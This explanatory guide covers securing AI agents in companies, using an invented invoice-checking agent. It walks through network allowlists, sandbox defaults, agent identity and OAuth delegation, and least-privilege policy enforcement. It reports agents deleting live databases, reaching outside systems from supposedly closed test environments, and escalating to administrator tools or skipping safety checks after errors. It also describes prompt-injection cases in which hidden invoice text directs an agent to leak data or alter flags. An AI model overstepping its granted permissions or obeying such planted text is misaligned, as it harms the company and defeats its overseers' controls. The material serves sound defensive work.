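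Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of everything the host can do. It fixed the problem by making the proxy reject requests that don't carry the session's own token. The rule in the table similarly requires the company's key. If the invoice store is rented cloud storage, its rule should likewise name the company's storage area and accept only the company's credential.

The fault was in Anthropic's custom proxy, while the established isolation software around the agent worked. Companies that write their own filters should probably spend most of their testing time on those filters.

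### Package registries and web search

A package registry is a public site from which programs download software components. Suppose the invoice agent has trouble reading a scan and tries to install a better text-recognition package. A network rule that allows access to the registry would let the agent download code that nobody at the company has examined. Many registries let anyone publish, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns about packages with names chosen to resemble legitimate ones.

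When an agent's job is predictable, such as checking invoices, the administrator can block access to the package registry and build the necessary packages into the container image. A coding agent's needs are less predictable, so the company could run an internal copy of the registry that holds only approved versions. It could also follow Codex's cloud design, in which set-up scripts can download packages and the agent then starts with no internet access.

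OpenAI also offers a ready-made allowlist for agents that need to download packages later. It has 71 entries, including github.com, google.com and microsoft.com. The list saves a lot of trial and error, but administrators should not mistake it for a minimal one. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can create a path for data exfiltration.

The sandbox's network rules may not control web search, because the search may run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's tools for searching the web and fetching pages follow their own permission rules, so the list of domains allowed for sandboxed commands doesn't limit them. Codex can search the web even when its commands have no network access. An administrator who has blocked the sandbox's network access must decide separately whether to allow web search.

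A web search brings in text written by strangers and sends out whatever the agent puts in the query. By default, Codex searches an index of web pages that OpenAI maintains, so the agent receives stored results instead of contacting the sites. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to hidden instructions but still advises treating the results as untrusted. The invoice agent has little need for search, since it can flag anything it doesn't understand.

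### A tariff sheet linked in an invoice

Some outside addresses are useful for checking invoices. A haulage company's invoice might include a fuel surcharge and a link to the tariff sheet that sets it. Without the sheet, the agent can't tell whether the surcharge is right.

If an agent may open any link it finds in an invoice, anyone who can submit an invoice could choose where the agent connects. The request might carry private data, and the page might contain further instructions for the agent.

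Suppose 60 of the night's 3,000 invoices contain such links, and 55 of those come from four regular hauliers. A separate scheduled script could download those four tariff sheets every evening, from addresses that staff have checked, and put them in the invoice store. The script never reads an invoice and has no access to the accounting system. The agent flags the other five invoices for a clerk, who spends ten minutes on each, or 50 minutes in total. If a fifth haulier becomes a regular, staff can approve its address too, or open it temporarily. The downloaded sheets are still untrusted text, but an instruction hidden in one can't give the agent a new place to send data.

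### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. If any one is missing, the attack fails, because the attacker has nothing worth stealing, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to collect the result.

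In October 2025, Meta published a similar design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. If its task requires all three, it needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The properties are close to Willison's, but Meta's third covers changing things as well as sending data out.

The invoice agent clearly handles private data and untrusted content. It may also have a way out, depending on how strictly one reads the phrase. It sends gigabytes to the model provider every night, but an outside attacker has no obvious way to collect anything there. The agent has all three of Meta's properties because it creates flags and reports, so somebody should check its work. The clerks who review its flags already do part of this.

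Silverlock proposes applying the idea over time, so that an agent can have outbound access until it receives protected data. In his example, which resembles the invoice agent, a nightly agent fetches a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The loop program withholds the report from the model until the network has closed the routes to the processor and to vendor support. Later, the agent reads a note in one ledger with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The loop program blocks the request, and the network would also block a direct connection.

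The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and some totals in a fixed format with no free text. This is a strong design for a task with a predictable order. But it was proposed by a company that sells network services, and Silverlock gives no results from using it. He acknowledges that data could still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over.

The three-condition rule is also limited because it mainly addresses theft. Meta's version lets an agent hold sensitive data and change it without supervision as long as the agent reads nothing untrusted, but the Replit and PocketOS agents deleted live databases without any attacker's help.

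It can also be hard to tell what counts as untrusted. In Anthropic's February exercise, the harmful instruction came from the agent's own user, who thought a colleague needed help. Classifying web pages and emails as untrusted would not have caught it.

Several connected agents can together meet all three conditions even when none does alone, for example, if the HR agent reads the invoice agent's reports. Administrators therefore have to apply the rule to connected agents as a group. Some useful agents need all three conditions, such as an email assistant that reads private messages, receives text from strangers and sends replies. A company can use the rule to decide where to supervise these agents or narrow the possible recipients, but the rule can't remove the conflict.

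### How coding agents set their defaults

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox with no network access. Anthropic's Claude Code has its sandbox off by default and instead asks the user before running most commands.

| Setting | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on a developer's computer | On | Off |
| Network access for sandboxed commands | Off | No domains allowed at first; the agent usually asks about each new one |
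| Web search | Available, using stored results | Follows separate permission rules |

Willison called it sensible that OpenAI keeps internet access off by default in the cloud version of Codex. On a developer's own computer, Codex's commands also have no network access until the developer turns it on, but they then get unrestricted outbound access unless the developer also turns on the feature that enforces network rules.

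Claude Code carries a similar risk. By default, it runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. They can also turn on the sandbox for every developer and have it block unlisted domains without prompting the developer.

Asking the user for permission provides less protection than it seems to. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely within limits set in advance.

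The 84% figure measures interruptions, not security, and Anthropic did not report how many people it covered or whether they read the remaining requests more carefully. Still, it is a good reason to decide on the usual destinations in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval for network egress where a mistake would do serious harm, and people are more likely to consider such a request carefully if they rarely get one. The invoice agent runs at 2 a.m., when nobody is awake to approve requests, so its proxy should block any that would otherwise need approval.

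The proxy should also log the connections it refuses. Anthropic found that customers' security software could not see inside the virtual machine that isolates Claude Cowork. A log kept outside the sandbox restores some of that visibility, and a refused connection from an agent that normally uses three hosts is worth investigating.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from test environments that staff thought were closed. Administrators should therefore test network rules from inside the sandbox before the first run and after every change. For the invoice agent, this means confirming that it can reach the three permitted hosts but cannot reach an unlisted website, the payroll server or the metadata address.

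## Whose identity and permissions the agent uses

Once a network rule lets the invoice agent connect to the accounting system, the identity the agent presents determines what it can do there. The administrator can provide that identity in four main ways.

### Four arrangements

The agent can sign in with an employee's credential and act as that user. It can share a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, with other programs. It can have its own identity. It can also have its own identity and act for a named user, so that each request identifies both the agent and the user.

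| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the logs show | What happens when the user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as the user | Everything the user can | The user's name | The agent stops when the company closes the user's account |
| Shares a service account | Everything that any program on the account needs | The account's name | Nothing changes, and the leaver may still know the password |
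| Own identity | Whatever the administrator granted this agent | The agent's name | The agent carries on, perhaps with nobody responsible for it |
| Own identity, acting for a named user | Only what both may do, if the system enforces this | Both names | The agent can't act for that person but still serves others |

Having the agent act as the user is the quickest option to set up. If a finance manager lets an invoice agent use her account, the agent can approve payments because she can, and if she is promoted, its access grows too. If a supplier's bank details change at 2 a.m., the log shows her name, and she has to convince an investigator that she didn't make the change. When she leaves the company, the agent's nightly job fails, and staff may take a while to work out why.

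A shared account collects the permissions of every program that uses it. If the invoice agent shares an account with a payroll export and a backup script, the agent can read payroll data. If the credential leaks, staff have to replace it in all three programs at once, which gives them a reason to put it off. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents erases accountability and makes access slow to revoke.

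The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and keeping a registry of approved agents. Systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry, and staff periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running. Microsoft adds that each agent needs a named owner and a written purpose. If the owner leaves, the company can see that it has to appoint another.

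An agent with its own identity can still have broad access. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent's first job is only to read. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants wider access than it intended instead of redesigning the role.

When an agent acts for a named user, the log can show who asked for an action as well as which program carried it out. Microsoft wants logs to include the role the agent used, the scope it had and an identifier that links the steps across systems. It says investigations can stall even when no logs are missing, because nobody decided beforehand whether the agent was using its own authority or a user's.

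The invoice agent needs two of these arrangements. It should use its own identity for the nightly run, because no one is making a request at 1 a.m. If staff can also ask it to recheck an invoice during the day, it should act on behalf of the person who asks.

### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

Many organisations mix these arrangements. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports on 228 IT and security professionals whom the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, surveyed online in January 2026. Respondents described how an agent's identity typically appears when it acts:

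| Identity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Application or workload identity, which belongs to a running program | 52% |
| Shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A person's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174% because many respondents chose more than one answer.

Aembit, which sells identity and access software for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. CSA's analysts interpreted the answers and claim in their report that most agents borrow an identity, but the percentages are of organisations, not agents. A company with one agent on a shared account and fifty with their own identities would appear in both rows. In addition, a workload identity may belong to one agent or to a whole application.

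The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), also overstates a result. Its title is based on the 68% of respondents who did not say they could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". Some of them may be able to do so fairly well, and 69% of respondents agreed they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them. The release also says that 85% of organisations use agents in production, which is hard to reconcile with the 18% who reported using no agents.

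Most respondents (57%) were confident that their agents had clearly defined identities and properly scoped access, though only 17% were very confident and 40% were moderately confident. Yet 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% held both views. They may have been thinking of other companies' agents when they answered the second question, or "moderately confident" may indicate little confidence.

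Only 18% of survey respondents said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions. 23% said it depends on the permissions of the person making the request, and 25% said it depends on predefined rules or automation logic. The survey is decent evidence that practice varies, but not of which arrangement leads to fewer incidents.

### Hardy's compiler

An agent that has its own identity and takes requests from other people can become a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

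Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX.

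Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. The code that wrote the output was correct until staff gave the compiler the extra permission. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

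Making the compiler refuse the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users were allowed to write there. Tymshare instead let programs choose which of their two authorities to use for each request. Under the customer's authority, the attempt to open the billing file would have failed. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the rules kept getting more complicated.

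Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which grant access to the program that holds them. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would keep a separate one for its statistics. A customer who was not allowed to write to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

### The procurement agent and the overlap rule

In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an organisation reviews an agent's broad permissions only at deployment, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The tool doesn't need permission to make payments or edit contracts, because the agent has both permissions and acts on requests that come through the tool. A risk assessment based on the tool's own permissions would miss this risk.

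One defence is to let the agent do only what both its own permissions and those of the person it is acting for allow. In this invented example, two employees ask the invoice agent for help.

| Operation | Agent's own permissions | Finance manager | Agent acting for the manager | Warehouse worker | Agent acting for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
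| Read suppliers' invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flag an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approve a payment | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The warehouse worker can't use the agent to read invoices that he isn't allowed to open himself. The overlap prevents the form of the problem in which someone with few permissions borrows those of a more powerful program. It would also have stopped the insider who got the patching agent to delete firewall logs, if his own account could not delete them.

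Limiting the agent to the overlap doesn't help when the user has the permission but someone else gives the instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as this kind of confused deputy, in which untrusted text causes the agent to act with the user's authority. Suppose the finance manager asks about an invoice, and hidden text in it tells the agent to remove the flags from that supplier's other invoices. If both she and the agent may remove flags, every permission check passes.

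The procurement attack could succeed in the same way. If the compromised tool sent its text while the agent was working for a manager, and both the agent and the manager could approve payments, the overlap in their permissions would include approval. Surapani and colleagues want the check to consider the source of the text that prompted an action, as well as who delegated the authority. Limiting permissions to the current task would also help, because an agent asked to explain one invoice doesn't need permission to change others.

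A strict overlap can also block legitimate work. Tymshare's customers presumably had no permission to write to the statistics file, so the rule would have protected the billing records but stopped the compiler from recording statistics. Programs need their own authority for such tasks. The invoice agent's tools for saving reports and sending logs already run under separate identities, so an employee who asks a question doesn't need permission to write to either store.

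An agent's memory can also bypass access controls. If the agent reads an invoice for the manager, keeps a note of the price and later uses the note to answer the warehouse worker, the accounting system can't block the answer because it receives no new request. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources. Keeping separate notes for each user would prevent the simplest version of this leak.

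### Delegating with a token

Companies often implement the fourth arrangement with OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another system with limited-scope tokens instead of a password. An authorisation server issues the tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can trade one token for another.

The standard distinguishes impersonation, where the system that receives the token can't distinguish the agent from the user, from delegation, where the token identifies both. Both kinds of token can have a limited scope and lifetime, but only delegation produces a log that names both the agent and the user.

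Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent at 10 a.m. to recheck one invoice against its purchase order. This example is invented, but its steps follow the standard.

1. The manager signs in to the chat tool and gets a token that covers reading invoices and purchase orders, creating flags and approving payments. An entry called "may_act" names the invoice agent as a program that may act for her.
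2. The program that runs the agent sends her token to the authorisation server, along with a token that identifies the agent. It asks for a new token for the accounting system, with permission to read purchase orders and create flags.
3. The server checks both tokens and the "may_act" entry, and compares the request with what the manager and the agent may each do. It then issues a token that expires after ten minutes. The token names the manager as its subject and the agent as the "actor", the party using her authority.
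4. The program attaches the new token to the agent's requests. The accounting system checks that the token is genuine, still valid and meant for that system, and that its scope covers each operation. It logs both names.

If text hidden in the invoice makes the agent try to approve the payment, the accounting system rejects the request because the token's scope doesn't include approval. The manager can still approve the payment from her own account after reading the agent's answer.

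Step 2 limits the token to one system because a program that requests several scopes at several systems is requesting every scope at every system. The agent needs to read from the invoice store and the accounting system, and to create flags in the accounting system. If it requested "read" and "create" for both systems in one token, it would also be requesting permission to create files in the invoice store. Using a separate token for each system avoids this.

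RFC 8693 leaves much of the security to the company. It doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. It also lets a company skip checking which program requests the exchange, in which case anyone who stole a token could exchange it for others. Cancelling the manager's original token doesn't automatically cancel the one the agent received. If she reports her laptop stolen at 10:04, the agent's token may keep working until it expires at 10:10, which is a good reason to keep its lifetime short.

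At night, no manager is present to start the process. The company could store a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new tokens when the user is absent, but the agent would then be using the manager's authority while she slept, and the job would probably stop when she left the company. It is simpler to give the agent a token under its own identity, with permission to read purchase orders and create flags. The token can expire at 4 a.m., when the agent's network rules also expire.

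### Passing less to a sub-agent

When the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to look up the purchase order, the sub-agent doesn't create flags, so it should receive a token that only lets it read purchase orders and that expires no later than the invoice agent's token. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next. The Australian Signals Directorate wants any delegation an agent starts without specific approval to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

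RFC 8693 lets a token record the chain by nesting one actor inside another. The sub-agent's token would name the manager as the subject, the sub-agent as the current actor and the invoice agent as an earlier one. But the accounting system must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, because they are only a history. So it would not detect that the sub-agent's token allowed more than the invoice agent's did.

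Before the authorisation server issues a token to a sub-agent, it has to check that the parent agent's token includes the requested permissions. If the invoice agent's sub-agent asks for permission to approve payments, the server should refuse because the invoice agent's token lacks that permission, even though the manager has it. A server that checked only the manager's permissions would let the sub-agent do something its parent could not.

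### Standards for agent identity

Two proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes OAuth and other internet standards, try to fill gaps in token exchange. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that existing standards don't define one consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the whole chain of actors through repeated exchanges. Both are individual drafts that expire in November and December 2026 unless renewed.

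NIST took comments on its February 2026 concept paper until 2 April. Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper, puts the number of formal responses at more than 600 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a talk he is due to give in November. The announcement describes the NCCoE's demonstration of agent identity and authorisation as still planned. The NCCoE has put a summary of the comments on a new resource hub and intends to add more material gradually.

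The concept paper mostly covers how to apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. It proposes a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products. The first phase covers agents inside companies, where staff can control both the agent and the systems it uses, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. The guide is not yet available, but administrators deploying an agent this year can use the standards NIST lists.

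The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a common way to connect agents to tools. The agent's side runs an MCP client, and each MCP server offers tools or data. In the July 2026 version, a client presents an OAuth token to a protected server. The token can grant narrow permissions, but the protocol doesn't cover how the authorisation server works internally, so the company has to decide how narrow to make them.

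Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol. Servers that support it and communicate over HTTP should follow the protocol's authorisation rules. Servers that run as local programs and communicate directly with the client should take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings and secrets already available on the machine. The administrator then has to make sure that none of those credentials is too powerful. The Railway token that the coding agent found on a PocketOS developer's computer is an example of the danger.

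The July version also sets stricter rules for credentials. The Agentic AI Foundation says a client must use its credentials only with the authorisation server that issued them. When an authorisation response identifies the server that issued it, the client must check that identity. According to WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, clients must also specify which MCP server a token is for, to keep a malicious server from obtaining tokens it could misuse. In the procurement scenario, this requirement could stop the compromised tool from using its token at the payment system, but the tool could still send the agent misleading text.

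### Should an agent inherit everything its user can do?

Inherited access is convenient because nobody has to predict what the agent will need, the agent rarely stops for lack of a permission, and its access normally ends when the company closes the user's account. Giving each agent a separate identity takes work. In the CSA survey, 43% of respondents estimated that setting up and maintaining authentication for a typical agent takes one to ten days, and another 7% said longer. At three days per agent, a hypothetical company with 40 agents would need 120 working days.

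Michael Scott, head of security at Immuta, which sells data access control software, takes the opposite view. In the Help Net Security interview *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he argues that companies should trust agents less than the people who use them. An agent may reach its goal in a way nobody anticipated when granting the permissions, for instance through an interface the user never meant it to touch. Immuta benefits if companies agree with him, but there is a good argument for his view that doesn't depend on his word.

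Employees collect permissions over the years, including many they never use. These unused permissions are already a risk, but employees rarely go looking for them. An agent that inherits them may try any that seem relevant, and anyone who can get the agent to read their text may be able to direct it to use them. Because the user keeps the same permissions, even an agent that made fewer mistakes than the user would add a second way to misuse them.

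Inherited access is easier to justify for a personal assistant that helps one employee with her own documents and calendar. Almost anything she can read might be relevant, so a short list of approved folders would cause constant refusals. She or the administrator might then give up and grant the assistant full access, including the right to delete.

A company can avoid this by letting the assistant read whatever its user can read, while limiting where it can send data and blocking a few operations such as paying, deleting and changing permissions. The administrator has to list only the blocked operations, which the employee carries out herself. This is less strict than least privilege, since the assistant can still read documents it doesn't need. The invoice agent's needs are easy to list, so the company has no reason to give it that extra access.

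## Limiting permissions to the current task

An assistant that inherits its user's read access would be fairly safe if it used only the access each task needed, but experiments suggest that agents often use more.

### Do agents use only what they need?

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested this with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the agent gets a task and six tools, each of which can complete it alone. Three are standard tools with narrow permissions, and the other three have more power than the task requires. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to raise the rate limit of an inventory service in a staging environment. A standard tool changes only that setting, while a more powerful one uses an administrator's override and skips the usual validation.

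Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient, so the agent never needs a powerful one. But the first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is unavailable. A second call works, and the powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones.

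Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to change more accounts or systems than the user had asked for. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, did so in 42% of the scenarios that offered administrator rights and 46% of those that offered a way around a safety check, but in only 13% of those where the powerful tools could affect more accounts or systems.

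Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after trying one standard tool and 35 times after trying two. The number of runs still going could not increase between stages, so the chance of escalating rose at least as steeply as these counts. An administrator who tests an agent only when everything works may therefore see little sign of the problem.

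The published rates also leave out some unnecessary uses of powerful tools. Every standard tool works on the second try, so an agent that has tried all three once still doesn't need a powerful one, but Yang and colleagues don't count its use at that point. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026 and counted uses both before and after that point. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool before trying all three standard tools in 18% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87%.

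For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the two figures were 1.5% and 7.9%, but it completed only 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each standard tool once, got three errors, and reported the failure without trying again, which is safe but leaves the task for someone else to finish.

### Training, instructions and labels

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably teach it to choose tools with narrower permissions. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a training method of this kind. Ministral-8B's score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, but its over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tasks in ToolPrivBench are legitimate, so learning to refuse harmful requests does not apply to them.

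Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues trained models on 1,994 worked examples and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a score. A run scored 1 if it finished with standard tools only, 0.3 if it tried all three standard tools before using a powerful one, and −1 if it used a powerful one sooner, with small adjustments for length. Qwen3-8B's over-privileged use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its results on general tests barely changed.

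The training scenarios were new but followed the same design as the test, including an error on the first call and success on the second, so the model may have partly learned that pattern. Training can also make other measures more effective. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for using no more authority than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues note that a written least-privilege instruction helped more after this training.

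Most companies can't retrain a model, but they can change its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. Parkinson and colleagues tried instructing models to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same permission level after a failure. They also tried labeling each tool with a class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The table shows results for five models with neither measure and with both.

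| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% → 16.2% | 70.4% → 63.4% | 6.4% → 12.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

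Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, they cut early use by 19 percentage points, but use after the model had tried all three standard tools rose by 15. The instruction did more than the labels to make models retry, and GPT-5.2 and Claude completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with both. Irrelevant labels didn't help. When the tool descriptions gave response times instead, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of early use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%, so administrators should test even harmless-looking changes to tool descriptions.

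All these results come from simulated tools with scripted errors. Real tools fail less predictably, and sometimes a failure is a good reason to try something else. The rates also depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues found over-privileged use in 55.9% of scenarios for LLaMA-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues found 12.9%, partly because in their runs the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition only once and tested the same generation of models as Yang and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, drafted the privilege labels but was not tested.

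### What to enforce outside the model

Suppose, hypothetically, that the invoice agent runs 250 nights a year, its lookup tool fails on 25 of them, and on those nights the agent behaves as GPT-5.2 did in the rerun. It would use an unnecessarily powerful tool about four times a year without guidance, and about 0.6 times a year with the instruction and the labels. That is a worthwhile improvement for a few lines of text, but if one of those tools could change suppliers' bank details, the company would not want the agent to use it even once. An invoice could also contain instructions to ignore the guidance.

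Code outside the model therefore has to block every operation that the company would not accept as part of the task. The model can then choose among the remaining operations, and guidance is useful there because a poor choice does limited harm.

### Levels of restriction

The company can limit an agent at five levels, according to Surapani and colleagues. The invoice agent's limits in this table are invented.

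| Level | What the limit controls | Limit for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model can see | Four tools, none of which can pay or delete |
| Calls | Whether the current step needs this tool | It may create a flag only after it has read the invoice |
| Arguments | Which record, file, recipient or amount the call may name | Only tonight's invoices |
| Data returned | How much of the result reaches the model | Prices and quantities, but not bank details |
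| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Permission to read one purchase order |

The simplest limit is to hide a tool from the model. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) points out that when a model can see a high-risk tool, a hidden instruction or a single mistaken step can lead it to call that tool. The paper proposes showing such a tool only when trusted evidence of authorisation exists. But a model can still try to call a tool it hasn't been shown. In the rerun of ToolPrivBench, LLaMA-3.1-8B called tools that weren't on its list in 96 of 544 scenarios, even without labels or special instructions. If a model guesses the name of a real tool, the program that runs the loop has to refuse the call.

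Bought-in software may not make this check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of frameworks for building agents. The audited frameworks let a developer choose an agent's tools, but by default they do not authorise each call. An agent with a tool for reading purchase orders can then read any order the tool can reach.

Limiting a tool's arguments and the data it returns is often more useful than shortening the list of tools, because most jobs need some tool that could do harm. The invoice agent must create flags, for example, but it doesn't need to flag last month's invoices. If the lookup tool removes bank details from a purchase order before returning it, no hidden instruction can make the model repeat them.

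Add-ons can also give an agent excess access. Agent skills, for example, are packages of instructions and code for a particular job. *SkillScope* (2026) checked 68,312 skills and identified 6,590, or nearly 10%, that could take actions the user's task didn't require. Restricting these skills to the task removed about 89% of the excessive actions triggered in tests, and legitimate tasks still finished.

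A model that delegates work to a sub-agent may also propose the sub-agent's permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before any model has seen the project's files or any tool's output. Sub-agents can only receive permissions within that ceiling. A hidden instruction in a file can influence what the main agent requests for a sub-agent, but it can't raise the ceiling.

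### How Progent writes and checks a policy

Each task needs its own limits. An administrator can write them for a nightly job, but not for every request an office assistant might receive. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) uses a model to write the limits and ordinary code to enforce them.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids calls that meet them. Rules that forbid calls take priority over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. It normally returns the reason for the block to the agent, so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

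A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The agent may then learn things that should change the policy. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, who asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent needs new permissions to do this, but once it has looked up the account's name, its permission to post can be limited to that account.

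After each tool call, a model checks whether the policy may need to change. It is given the call but not the result, so text planted in the result can't influence this decision. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not.

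If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the new one allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If it didn't, the change widens the agent's access and needs approval. The model may propose a foolish or malicious change, but its reasons don't affect the solver's answer.

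### A policy for one invoice

The invoice agent's work repeats, so the company can use a fixed template and fill it in for each invoice. Suppose invoice 417 came from supplier 88, according to the portal where suppliers upload their invoices. The agent gets this invented policy while it works on that invoice:

| Tool | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read scan | Allow if the invoice number is 417 |
| Look up purchase order | Allow if the order belongs to supplier 88 |
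| Create flag | Allow if the invoice number is 417 and the reason is one of six fixed codes |
| Any other tool | Block |

The agent reads the scan, which refers to purchase order 48213. If that order belongs to supplier 88, the lookup goes ahead. The prices don't match, so the agent creates a flag with the code for a price difference. The program that runs the loop adds the result to the nightly report, and the agent moves on to invoice 418 with a new policy.

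Suppose the scan also contains hidden instructions to look up the orders of supplier 91, a competitor, and put their prices in the flag. The policy blocks the lookup because the orders belong to a different supplier. Even without that block, the agent could not put the prices in the flag, because the flag doesn't allow free text.

If a model now proposed allowing lookups for suppliers 88 and 91, the solver would find a call for supplier 91 that the old policy blocked, and the change would need approval. A proposal to allow only order 48213 would take effect at once. But if the agent kept that narrower policy for the next invoice, it would need approval to look up any other order. Starting a new policy for each invoice avoids 3,000 such requests a night.

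The policy would not stop hidden text from persuading the agent that the prices match, because that requires no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires and attacks that change only what the agent writes.

### Progent's results and costs

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and attackers plant instructions in the text that the tools return. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios. The agent used GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies. To represent a careless user, the researchers set the tests to approve every request for wider access automatically.

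Attackers succeeded in 39.9% of AgentDojo attempts without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, their success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

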